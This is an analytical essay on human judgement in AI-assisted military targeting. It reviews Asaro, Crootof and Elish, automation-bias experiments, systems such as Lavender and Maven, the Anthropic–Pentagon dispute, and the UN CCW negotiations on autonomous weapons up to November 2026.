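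Asaro wrote about this problem before he called for a ban. His magazine article on remotely operated weapons, "Modeling the Moral User: Designing Ethical Interfaces for Tele-Operation" (2009), starts from the premise that any safety-critical system that relies on human decisions affects how its users make them. A remotely operated weapon is such a system, so the people who design its screen have some influence over who gets shot.

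A drone operator's screen might show a man with a rifle, a red box around him and the figure "87%". Another might also show that he has been standing at a school gate for twenty minutes among other parents. The same operator, with the same conscience and rules, could easily shoot in the first case and hold fire in the second. This matters even if no part of the weapon is autonomous. Asaro's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) makes this point explicitly, citing his then-recent work on remote operation to show that one can question the morality of military robots without first proving that autonomy is a major change.

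In his 2012 article, Asaro set conditions for a legitimate decision to kill. The person who verifies the target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Under these conditions, an officer with five seconds to decide has too little time, even if she is experienced. If she has an hour but only the software's own summary, she lacks good information because she has nothing to check the summary against.

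Asaro also asks who is at fault when the conditions are not met. We tend to blame people less for decisions made under extreme stress or without the facts. He concludes that it is irresponsible to design a system that regularly puts people in that position, because its design leaves nobody fully responsible. He anticipates the objection that hurried people would decide no better than a machine. He answers that if an army has degraded its officers' judgement to the level of a machine's, that is no reason to lower the standard for judging their decisions.

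This is a good answer to anyone who argues that an autonomous weapon is no worse than an exhausted person pressing a button. But the conditions cover only what the officer is able to do, so an officer who meets them all can still approve a target without thinking. Asaro also doesn't say how much time or information is enough. The lists of conditions for meaningful human control were attempts to fill that gap, with limited success.

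### The trap of adding a person

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) examine what happens when lawmakers require a person to take part in an algorithm's decisions, in hospitals and welfare offices as well as in war. They take no position on which decisions machines should make, partly, they say, because they generally can't agree.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think lawmakers often fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", which is to assume that a machine can do the routine work if a person is added to catch its strange mistakes. This seems obvious because machines are fast, consistent and never bored, while people understand context and can cope with situations they have never seen before. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the first of which the psychologist Paul Fitts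 drew up for air traffic control in 1951.

Someone who used to look for targets now watches a machine look for them, and people are bad at staying alert while they watch something that usually works. Their own skill at finding targets fades without practice. They may be slow enough to lose the advantage of the machine's speed and still not have enough time to use their knowledge of context. It is also odd to ask people to supervise a system that an organisation bought because it performs better than they do.

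The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors, shows how a failure can arise from the combination of human and machine. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain reasonably distrusted it and used it in manual mode. He did not know that this made things worse by switching off several safeguards and letting different stations take over the steering without the crew noticing. The screen showed which station had control, but in such small type that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The crew thought they had lost control of the ship, and it hit another vessel.

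Adding a person can still help a good deal. Michigan once used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involved, and an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the cases, 44% were wrong. Crootof and colleagues rightly treat this as a reason to have reviewers, but it is also a warning, because reviewers who were presumably in no danger still let through many false accusations.

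### What the officer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues recommend that anyone who requires a human in the loop first state what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles, and a person can fill several at once. Two of them, keeping people in work and helping users deal with a machine, matter little here. The table applies the other seven to an officer in a targeting cell, the team that reviews possible targets and passes them on for attack.

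| Role | What the officer would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting the software's mistakes | Evidence from another source, time to compare it, and the power to reject a target |
| Stopping the system when it malfunctions | A clear warning, a way to shut it down, and practice in doing so |
| Giving reasons for the attack | An understanding of why the software proposed this target |
| Respecting the target's dignity | Enough time and information to consider the person |
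| Being accountable | Real authority over the result, or else she only takes the blame |
| Slowing the process down | A pace that nobody can force her to exceed |
| Showing that the army has done something | Only to be present |

The roles can conflict. A commander who wants the officer to slow the process down should be pleased if she approves ten targets a day, while one who wants her only to catch mistakes may ask why she does not approve fifty. If nobody has said which role she has, her superiors will probably judge her by how many targets she approves, because that is easy to count.

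The list also makes the disagreement between Asaro and Crootof easier to state. Asaro wants a human partly for the sake of the person under attack, so he would keep the officer even if she made the cell less accurate. In 2016 Crootof rejected readings of "control" that put civilians at greater risk. The 2023 article is a little more open to sacrificing accuracy for dignity, which it calls "debatably worthwhile". But it is about algorithms in general, and its three authors may well have settled on "debatably" because they disagreed.

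Their other main recommendation is to regulate the whole system instead of only the human. American railway regulators already do something like this. Designers of automatic train control must keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, have the system show her what it is doing and why, and use no more than seven colours on the display. Railways must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happened.

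An army could adopt the last rule quite easily. Suppose it justifies its software by assuming that officers will catch four out of five misidentified targets. During exercises, it could add known false targets to the queue and count how many the officers approve. If they catch only one in five, they are not correcting errors at the rate the army assumed, even if its manual gives them that role.

The army would also have to look at the pressures on its officers. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that doctors can overrule it, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks prosecution. An officer is in a similar position if her superiors will ask her to explain every target she rejected that turns out to have been real, but will never ask about her approvals.

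### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) describes how a person can be blamed for an accident they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

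One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on made it look as if there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which turned a small accident into a large one. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators made the mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and the managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

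After the McCain collision, the navy charged the captain with homicide. According to Crootof and colleagues, it then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the ship's navigation system on other destroyers.

An officer who approves targets could easily become a moral crumple zone. If a strike kills a family, investigators will find her name next to the approval, and the army can say that a human made the decision. The people who set the software's threshold, or decided how many targets she had to review each hour, are much harder to find. She would probably not go to prison for an honest mistake, but she could lose her career and have to live with the deaths.

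Elish's idea implies that responsibility should roughly match control, so "a human approved it" is a poor answer to the accountability gap unless the human could have done otherwise and had some reason to. Some operators are still at fault because they are careless, and an officer who approves targets she has not looked at deserves blame even if the system encouraged her.

### What the experiments measured

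Psychologists call people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems "automation bias". A person can fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. The opposite failing, "algorithm aversion", is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

There is little evidence about soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report an experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, run in May 2025. (Lauren Kahn, the first author, is not the Leonard Kahn who wrote about dignity.) The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had been to university. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

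Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to identify them as their own side's or the enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

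The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians, whether one uses the rates in Kahn and colleagues' text (6.5% and 11.6%) or those in their summary tables (14% and 23%). Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), but whether it was human made almost no difference. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that their training may be the reason.

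The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, who were barely beating chance because there were only two possible answers. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who are usually right. Kahn and colleagues say they control for individual differences in their tests, but the raw gap in switching may partly reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than a wiser attitude to AI. The civilians also took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI.

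The cadets sensibly put more trust in a system labeled as tested, which is encouraging in one way, but in this experiment the label did not predict whether the advice was right. They were relying on an assurance, as an officer in a war would often have to do.

The results are weak evidence about combat. The cadets were students in their early twenties who received a small course bonus for taking part. They had not gone thirty hours without sleep, and their mistakes killed no one. The advice also seems to have been wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a targeting system that inaccurate. The difference in accuracy could matter a lot, because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals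 in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully.

People can also err by trusting a machine too little, and one of the best-known disasters involving an automated weapon may be an example. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification. Crootof, however, writes that Aegis mislabelled the aircraft.

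### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces already use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. In Gaza, the Israeli army used two of them, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, which marked individual men as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. The magazine reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

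At 20 seconds per target, one officer can approve 180 people in an hour. If one in ten is a mistake, about 18 of them are not militants, and checking that each target is male will catch almost none of these errors. On these figures, the officer would fail at least two of Asaro's conditions because he lacks both the time and the information to decide.

The figures are in dispute. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This would reflect better on the individual officers, but it doesn't settle whether human judgement was adequate. If a commander decided that 90%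 certainty was enough, that one choice affected thousands of people, and whoever reviewed a name afterwards was working within that threshold.

Ukraine uses several systems, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, to combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Kahn and colleagues mention no comparable dispute about how long Ukrainian officers take to review a target.

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, the staff time available for each target also falls to a hundredth. A target that had taken 50 hours of combined staff time would now get 30 minutes for all the work people still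 do, including the legal checks.

The officer who gives the approval doesn't necessarily have only a hundredth of the time she used to have, because much of the old work was probably copying data between systems, which takes no moral judgement. But some of those 2,000 people could also have noticed that a building looked wrong, and an army that removes them loses those chances.

In the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Senior commanders received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and Kahn and colleagues call such software a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. In March, a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on an Iranian school, according to a New York Times report cited in Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). Democrats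 in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had played a part. It is impossible to tell from the strike alone, because an out-of-date map or a hurried officer can produce the same result as bad software.

Faster information is not bad in itself, because a commander who gets intelligence in ten minutes instead of ten hours could spend some of the time saved thinking about it. Whether she does depends on whether the army uses the software to decide more carefully or to attack more targets. In Iran, the software seems to have been used at least to attack more targets.

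### A red line at autonomy

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was partly about limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October, the company asked the full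 court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

A restriction on autonomous weapons would not have affected the button-presser, because software that proposes a thousand targets to a tired officer is not an autonomous weapon if she approves each one. An army could therefore comply fully with such a restriction and still let the software choose the targets in practice. The Pentagon official's assurance to Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously could likewise be true and give very little information about how the officers who approve the targets spend their time.

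The restriction on full autonomy is much easier to check than a rule about the quality of human approval. A company or a court can find out whether a weapon fires without approval, but it would struggle to find out whether an officer thought before approving a strike. The restriction also rules out killing without human approval, which Asaro considers wrong in itself. But it needs to be paired with a rule about the quality of approval, and none of Anthropic's reported demands was such a rule.

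### Before anyone asks for approval

Asaro's conditions assume that the officer could decide properly if she had enough time and information. Davidovic argues that a new type of software, agents built on large language models, undermines this assumption. These agents receive a goal in ordinary language, break it into steps, carry out the steps with tools such as databases and sensors, and repeat the process until they determine that the goal has been met.

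She expects armies to use these agents for "data fusion", or combining reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Anduril, an American defence company, already sells a system called Lattice that does this with thousands of sensors. There is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its centre. But the worry is plausible, because the Pentagon promised in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution".

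In one of her examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. Older software would typically show the highest-confidence reading, perhaps with a note of how many other sensors agreed. An agent might instead infer that the mismatch is significant. It could then send another drone to look, retrieve from memory a similar pattern that preceded an ambush, and raise its estimate of the threat. It might show an officer a possible target only after these steps.

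By then the agent has made several choices that people used to make. It has interpreted the commander's goal, chosen which evidence to trust, decided when it had enough and picked the moment to involve a human. Even if engineers have written a rule about when to ask a person, a language model may be interpreting it. The agent has also chosen what information the officer sees, however much time and training she has and however carefully she considers it.

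Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why an army hit one target rather than another. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police did not tell her about his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the police left out explains why he was charged. When agents select the data, she concludes, a human's final approval is "little more than window-dressing".

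The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that the problem is older than AI, because commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. Now an agent selects it instead. An officer can ask an intelligence analyst why she left out a report. She may have had doubts of her own, and she can be held responsible for hiding the report. An agent can also produce an explanation, but the officer has trouble knowing whether it is the real reason for what the agent did.

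Davidovic's conclusion also seems too strong for some cases. An officer who can look at the original video, and who sometimes rejects the agent's proposals, still helps determine which targets the army attacks. How much her judgement affects the choice depends on how often she disagrees with the agent and whether she has independent grounds for doing so, and an army could measure this.

One objection is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that human judgement is not needed at every step, but thinks these agents revise their plans so much that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's would adequately explain the result. Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She replies that it does too much too quickly for a person to follow, so another AI would have to monitor it. The human would then be judging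 whether the monitor works, not whether the target is a rocket launcher.

Davidovic thinks that armies cannot justifiably use such agents for these tasks in the foreseeable future, but she regards a ban as unrealistic. She recommends that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot work, and put more effort into testing, including tests of people and agents together, and into fixed limits that no language model interprets. She also wants governments to decide how far human judgement may be from the result, based on why they wanted that judgement.

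Asaro would probably accept her diagnosis but reject the remedy, because even a well-tested agent leaves no human to make the decision he requires. But her argument is also a problem for him. An agent that finds the convoy, identifies it and tracks it has automated only the steps of the kill chain before "target" and "engage". If an officer then approves the target, the system is not autonomous by his definition, even if the officer had no way of finding out that the trucks were carrying flour.

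## Whether states would accept a ban, 2012–2026

Others had called a ban unrealistic before Davidovic. In a 2012 policy paper, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote that the evolution of autonomous weapons was "inevitable but incremental", and that treaties to prohibit them were therefore unworkable. Asaro answered them in his 2012 article.

### Inevitable, and by small steps

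Asaro points out that "inevitable" can mean several things. If it means only that engineers will be able to build autonomous weapons, he agrees, since a ban would otherwise be unnecessary. But it doesn't follow that armies will adopt them. Electric cars had existed for a century, he wrote, and few people would have called the switch to them inevitable. Electric cars have since become common, largely because governments subsidised them, which is consistent with his point that adoption depends on choices. If Anderson and Waxman meant that machines will inevitably learn to obey the law of war, they were guessing about technology that did not exist.

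Asaro also argues that a state can ban a weapon it already uses. In 2012 he believed that nobody was using autonomous weapons yet, so this argument has turned out to matter more than he expected. He says the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have not eliminated either weapon, but manufacturers find it harder to profit from them and armies that use them damage their reputations. A ban on autonomous weapons could push engineers towards systems that help people decide.

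Each state decides separately whether to build autonomous weapons. Suppose two rival armies would both prefer a world without autonomous drones, but each fears being the only one without them. Both may then build the drones, although neither had to. The usual remedy is a treaty, which works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, predict that some advanced states would urge everyone to accept "meaningful human control" while secretly developing weapons that lack it. Asaro says only that a ban "should not prove exceptionally more or less difficult" to implement than other arms control treaties.

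The claim about small steps is harder to dismiss. Anderson and Waxman describe a progression from weapons with a human in the loop, to weapons with a human on the loop, to weapons that request permission only if they detect civilians. No obvious point in this progression separates highly automated weapons from autonomous ones, and armies can judge each new weapon on its merits.

Asaro calls this an inverted slippery slope. He argues that if a series of seemingly harmless steps leads somewhere unacceptable, that is a reason to find a principle for where to stop. His principle is that a human must be meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force. This doesn't require a natural boundary, since legislators set speed limits even though there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. But police can measure a car's speed from the roadside, whereas nobody outside an army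 can easily measure how much an operator contributed to an attack.

Anderson and Waxman also think states should act. They propose that the United States and its allies work out common standards informally as the technology develops, and that any treaty should come later and mostly record what states already do. They think early negotiations lock governments into rigid positions and produce sweeping language. Under their standards, the choice between humans and machines would depend only on which does less harm. Their plan depends on the leading military powers choosing to limit themselves and telling each other more about their weapons than they would like, as Anderson and Waxman concede.

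### Eight qualities of a successful ban

To assess whether a ban was feasible, Crootof reviewed nine past attempts to ban or severely restrict a weapon, from the crossbow to the blinding laser. She counted a ban as successful if states adopted it and used the weapon less as a result. She found eight qualities that seem to make success more likely.

| Quality | A historical case | Autonomous weapons in 2015, according to Crootof |
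|---|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless suffering | States banned explosive bullets in 1868 on this ground | No, because a robot's bullet wounds like a soldier's |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Campaigners said this of antipersonnel mines | No, because armies can use some of them discriminately |
| It is ineffective | Biological weapons had little use for powerful states | No, because some react faster than people can |
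| Other weapons can do the same job | Lasers that dazzle can replace lasers that blind | Often not |
| The ban is clear and narrow | The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex specifying chemicals | Doubtful, because states did not yet know what they would be giving up |
| Earlier rules exist | A CCW protocol restricted mines before the 1997 treaty banned them | None that were directly relevant |
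| The public is concerned and campaigners are active | Campaigners helped bring about the bans on mines and cluster munitions | Yes, because of a strong campaign |
| Enough states are committed | The 2008 cluster munitions ban had 89 parties by 2015, but not China, Russia or the United States | No, because only a few states wanted an outright ban |

None of these qualities is decisive. Chemical weapons are useful in battle, yet the ban on them is one of the more effective weapons bans. Nuclear weapons are about as indiscriminate as a weapon can be, and people have campaigned against them for decades, but no state that has them has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

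Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had deployed one. Crootof found no recorded violations, but she thinks the laser ban is a poor precedent because armies gave up very little. They could still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, as American soldiers did at Iraqi checkpoints in 2006. But the same facts fit Asaro's claim that a ban can redirect development, since armies went on to use the permitted kind of laser.

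Support for banning a weapon can disappear quickly, as it did for bombing from the air. In 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years, and 24 of them ratified the declaration. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. When states tried to renew the ban in 1907, France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify the renewal. This history suggests that a weapon is easier to ban before it proves useful, but that such an early ban may not last once it does.

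The submarine treaties of 1930 and 1936, which Crootof counts among the failed bans, were really regulations. They allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship only after getting the people on board to safety. A submarine has no room for them and depends on staying hidden, so obeying the rule made it nearly useless against merchant ships. In the Second World War, every state with submarines except Japan broke the rule. This should worry Crootof as much as Asaro, because it suggests that regulating a weapon can fail as completely as banning it if obeying the rules takes away the weapon's main advantage.

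Crootof concluded that, of the qualities she considered, only the campaign clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were inconclusive or counted against one. She also saw a dilemma about definitions. States would sign a treaty that defined autonomy very narrowly, because it would cover nothing they had, but they would refuse a broader one that covered weapons they considered necessary. Enforcement would be unusually difficult, as outsiders could not even establish whether South Korea's sentry gun was able to fire without permission.

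Crootof's eight qualities, drawn from nine cases, explain past outcomes better than they predict future ones. She does not say how much weight each should have, but she calls the commitment of states the best single indicator. This seems right, though it is almost true by definition.

### The regulation Crootof proposed

Crootof agrees with Asaro that states should act early. She argues that if they do nothing, international law will develop from whatever armies do, and lawyers will only be able to describe it. She disagrees with lawyers who think existing law is enough, partly because that law does little to limit weapons research or the spread of weapons.

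Crootof prefers a framework convention, a treaty that sets out definitions and general principles but leaves disputed questions to later protocols. States could join it without giving up much. She admits that such a treaty would have little force, and that it arguably "just kicks the can further down the road". Alternatively, states could add a sixth protocol to the CCW, or negotiate outside the CCW if talks there failed.

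She offers several options for the content of a treaty. One is to require regular human consent for a weapon to keep operating. A loitering munition, for instance, might have to receive its operator's consent every ten minutes and shut itself down otherwise. But an enemy could then switch the weapon off by jamming the radio, so armies would have the same reason to ignore this rule as submarine captains had to ignore theirs. Another option is to allow autonomous weapons in outer space and the deep sea but not in cities. States could also require the weapons to stay in one place, or affirm that a state is responsible for what the weapons it uses do. If states could not agree on a treaty, experts could write an unofficial manual, as they had done for cyber warfare.

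Crootof also suggests that states might restrict the weapons to non-human targets. Asaro and the Red Cross later demanded something close to this, so "ban" and "regulation" are less opposed than the titles of the two articles imply. A treaty that prohibited autonomous weapons from targeting people and set conditions for the rest would give Asaro much of what he wants, and would also be a version of an option Crootof listed.

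The Red Cross's proposal takes this two-tier form. It would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) was still pressing for it at the last session of the UN expert group. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots wants the same two tiers, except that its ban would cover weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, rather than unpredictable ones. So the leading advocates of a treaty no longer ask for the complete ban that Crootof predicted would fail.

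### From five states to 163

Five states called for a ban at the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, according to a report that Crootof cites. The talks then moved slowly, and the parties did not ask their expert group to produce anything definite until 2023. The group was then to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature, according to the CCW High Contracting Parties (2025). An "instrument" can be anything from a binding treaty to a political declaration.

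The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft that delegates revised from session to session. He says in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the delegates had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, plus many informal consultations.

Support for negotiating a treaty from this draft grew quickly toward the end of this period. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that the number rose to more than 70 during a single week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, about half of the convention's 128 members.

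The UN General Assembly, which can pass a resolution by majority vote, put pressure on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), any one of which can block a decision there. In resolution 80/57, it called on them to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

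The 163 states in the vote did not necessarily all want binding rules, because an instrument can be non-binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. That is far more than in 2014, but a smaller majority than the vote suggests.

### What the experts agreed

Delegates changed the draft a good deal before the expert group adopted its report in September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

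An earlier version, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025, forbids attacking civilians with autonomous weapons, which the law already forbids with any weapon. It also forbids states to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. The second prohibition would add to the law of armed conflict, which mostly governs how armies use weapons and not which ones they own.

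According to the chair's summary, the adopted text characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and contains measures on accountability. It requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and it requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law.

Most of this text is closer to Crootof's position than to Asaro's. Its characterisation resembles her definition, and it takes existing law as its standard and adds safeguards over the whole life of a weapon. Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked delegates whether people could exercise control before the weapon selects its target. If they can, an officer who studies a wood and then launches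 a Harpy may satisfy the requirement, as Crootof thinks he should.

The 2026 text's requirement of human judgement supports Asaro's position. In 2015, Crootof could say that no treaty required anything of the kind. The 2026 text is not a treaty, but Russia and the United States both joined a consensus on it, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

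However, the text's reason for the requirement differs from Asaro's. Asaro wants a human to decide because of what an attacker owes to the person who may die. The experts want human judgement because it helps armies obey the law, a reason that would disappear if a machine someday obeyed the law better by itself. The draft also lacked the rule Asaro cares about most, a ban on targeting people, which the ICRC was still asking to have added at the final session. Panama regretted that the adopted report left out ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control.

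### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. Before the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The talks ran past their deadline and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a mandate for those negotiations.

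According to Anews, the expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it with "develop", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

This is more than the 2023 mandate, under which the group could only formulate elements and could not address their legal nature. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Human Rights Watch and its partners had asked for a one-year treaty negotiation, but they got a two-year process with no promise of a treaty.

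The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that there was no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. In earlier rounds of the talks, Israel had likewise argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

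The argument from existing law is a fair objection to much of the experts' text, because a treaty that prohibited only weapons nobody can use lawfully would forbid little that armies may do now. But it doesn't apply to a ban on targeting people, which supporters want because it would be a new rule. Relying on existing law also leaves each government to interpret human control for itself, so Russia could say a weapon was under human control when its neighbours would disagree.

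The American statement in September was more favourable to the process. The US delegate praised the group's agreement on characterisation and human judgement but said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. If engineers update a drone's recognition software every week, requiring a full review each time would ground the drone, but never requiring another would make the first review pointless. The United States wanted several years of work, smaller groups on technical subjects and voluntary exchanges about military practice, much as Anderson and Waxman had recommended.

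Other states were reluctant too. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the experts' last day that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. India wanted time for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. It added that states live in different "security realities", presumably meaning that a country with hostile neighbours cannot safely accept the same restrictions as one without them.

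Treaty supporters answered that more discussion would not help. Austria said that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the questions the group had left open, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibited those weapons. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted negotiations to start before the weapons became entrenched in military practice. Crootof had given the same reason for urging regulation in 2015.

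Both sides have a point about the remaining work, but diplomats could settle the rules on software updates as easily while negotiating a treaty as while developing an instrument. The choice of verb mattered because some governments did not want to commit to being bound. Reports of the final night support this reading. According to a Guardian account cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia prolonged the talks to prevent stricter limits.

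### The eight qualities in 2026

Nothing has changed about the suffering these weapons cause or whether they are inherently indiscriminate. A drone's warhead does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target, and some autonomous weapons are still easy to use lawfully.

The effectiveness of autonomous weapons is a stronger argument against a ban now than it was in 2015, when Crootof's best examples were guns that shot down missiles. Since then, jamming in Ukraine has given both armies a reason to want autonomous drones. Seeking a complete ban in 2026 would be like trying to renew the balloon declaration after the aeroplane was invented.

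Whether other weapons can replace a banned one depends on what states want to prohibit. Nothing replaces an automatic gun against a missile that is seconds away. But an army that gave up drones that choose people as targets could still use drones that steer themselves only at the end of the flight, after an operator has picked the target. These are a good substitute, though less useful if the enemy can jam the link before the operator has found anyone to attack.

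The proposed rules have improved most in clarity and narrowness. States have agreed on what they are discussing, and the two-tier proposal would still allow the Phalanx. That largely resolves Crootof's dilemma about definitions. It does little for enforcement, since software may be the only difference between a drone that picks its own targets and one that does not. A treaty could require armies to keep records of each attack, but this would help enforcement only if they showed those records to others.

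There are still no binding rules specific to autonomous weapons. But the experts' text and the eleven earlier guiding principles might serve the same role as the CCW's mine protocol did before the mine ban, if states come to treat them as a minimum standard.

Campaigners remain active, and the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross have joined their call for a treaty. Public surveys also suggest support for one, with the qualifications discussed earlier. Support of this kind already favoured a ban in 2015, but it has not been enough to bring one about.

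Support among states has grown much broader, but it still excludes most of the states that matter most. Crootof thought support might snowball, and it has. She also wrote that a ban is hardly successful if the states that make and use the weapon stay out, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably do so. One exception is Ukraine, which LB.ua lists among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, although few armies have more reason to want these weapons.

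Crootof was therefore right that states would not accept a complete ban. But she offered regulation as the realistic alternative, and more than eleven years later states have not agreed on binding regulation either. The same governments object to both, mainly because they do not want to be bound. Anderson and Waxman's forecast has been somewhat more accurate so far. They expected an early push for a treaty to fail and states to converge slowly on minimum standards, though the convergence has come through the formal talks they distrusted and has included far more states than a few leading powers.

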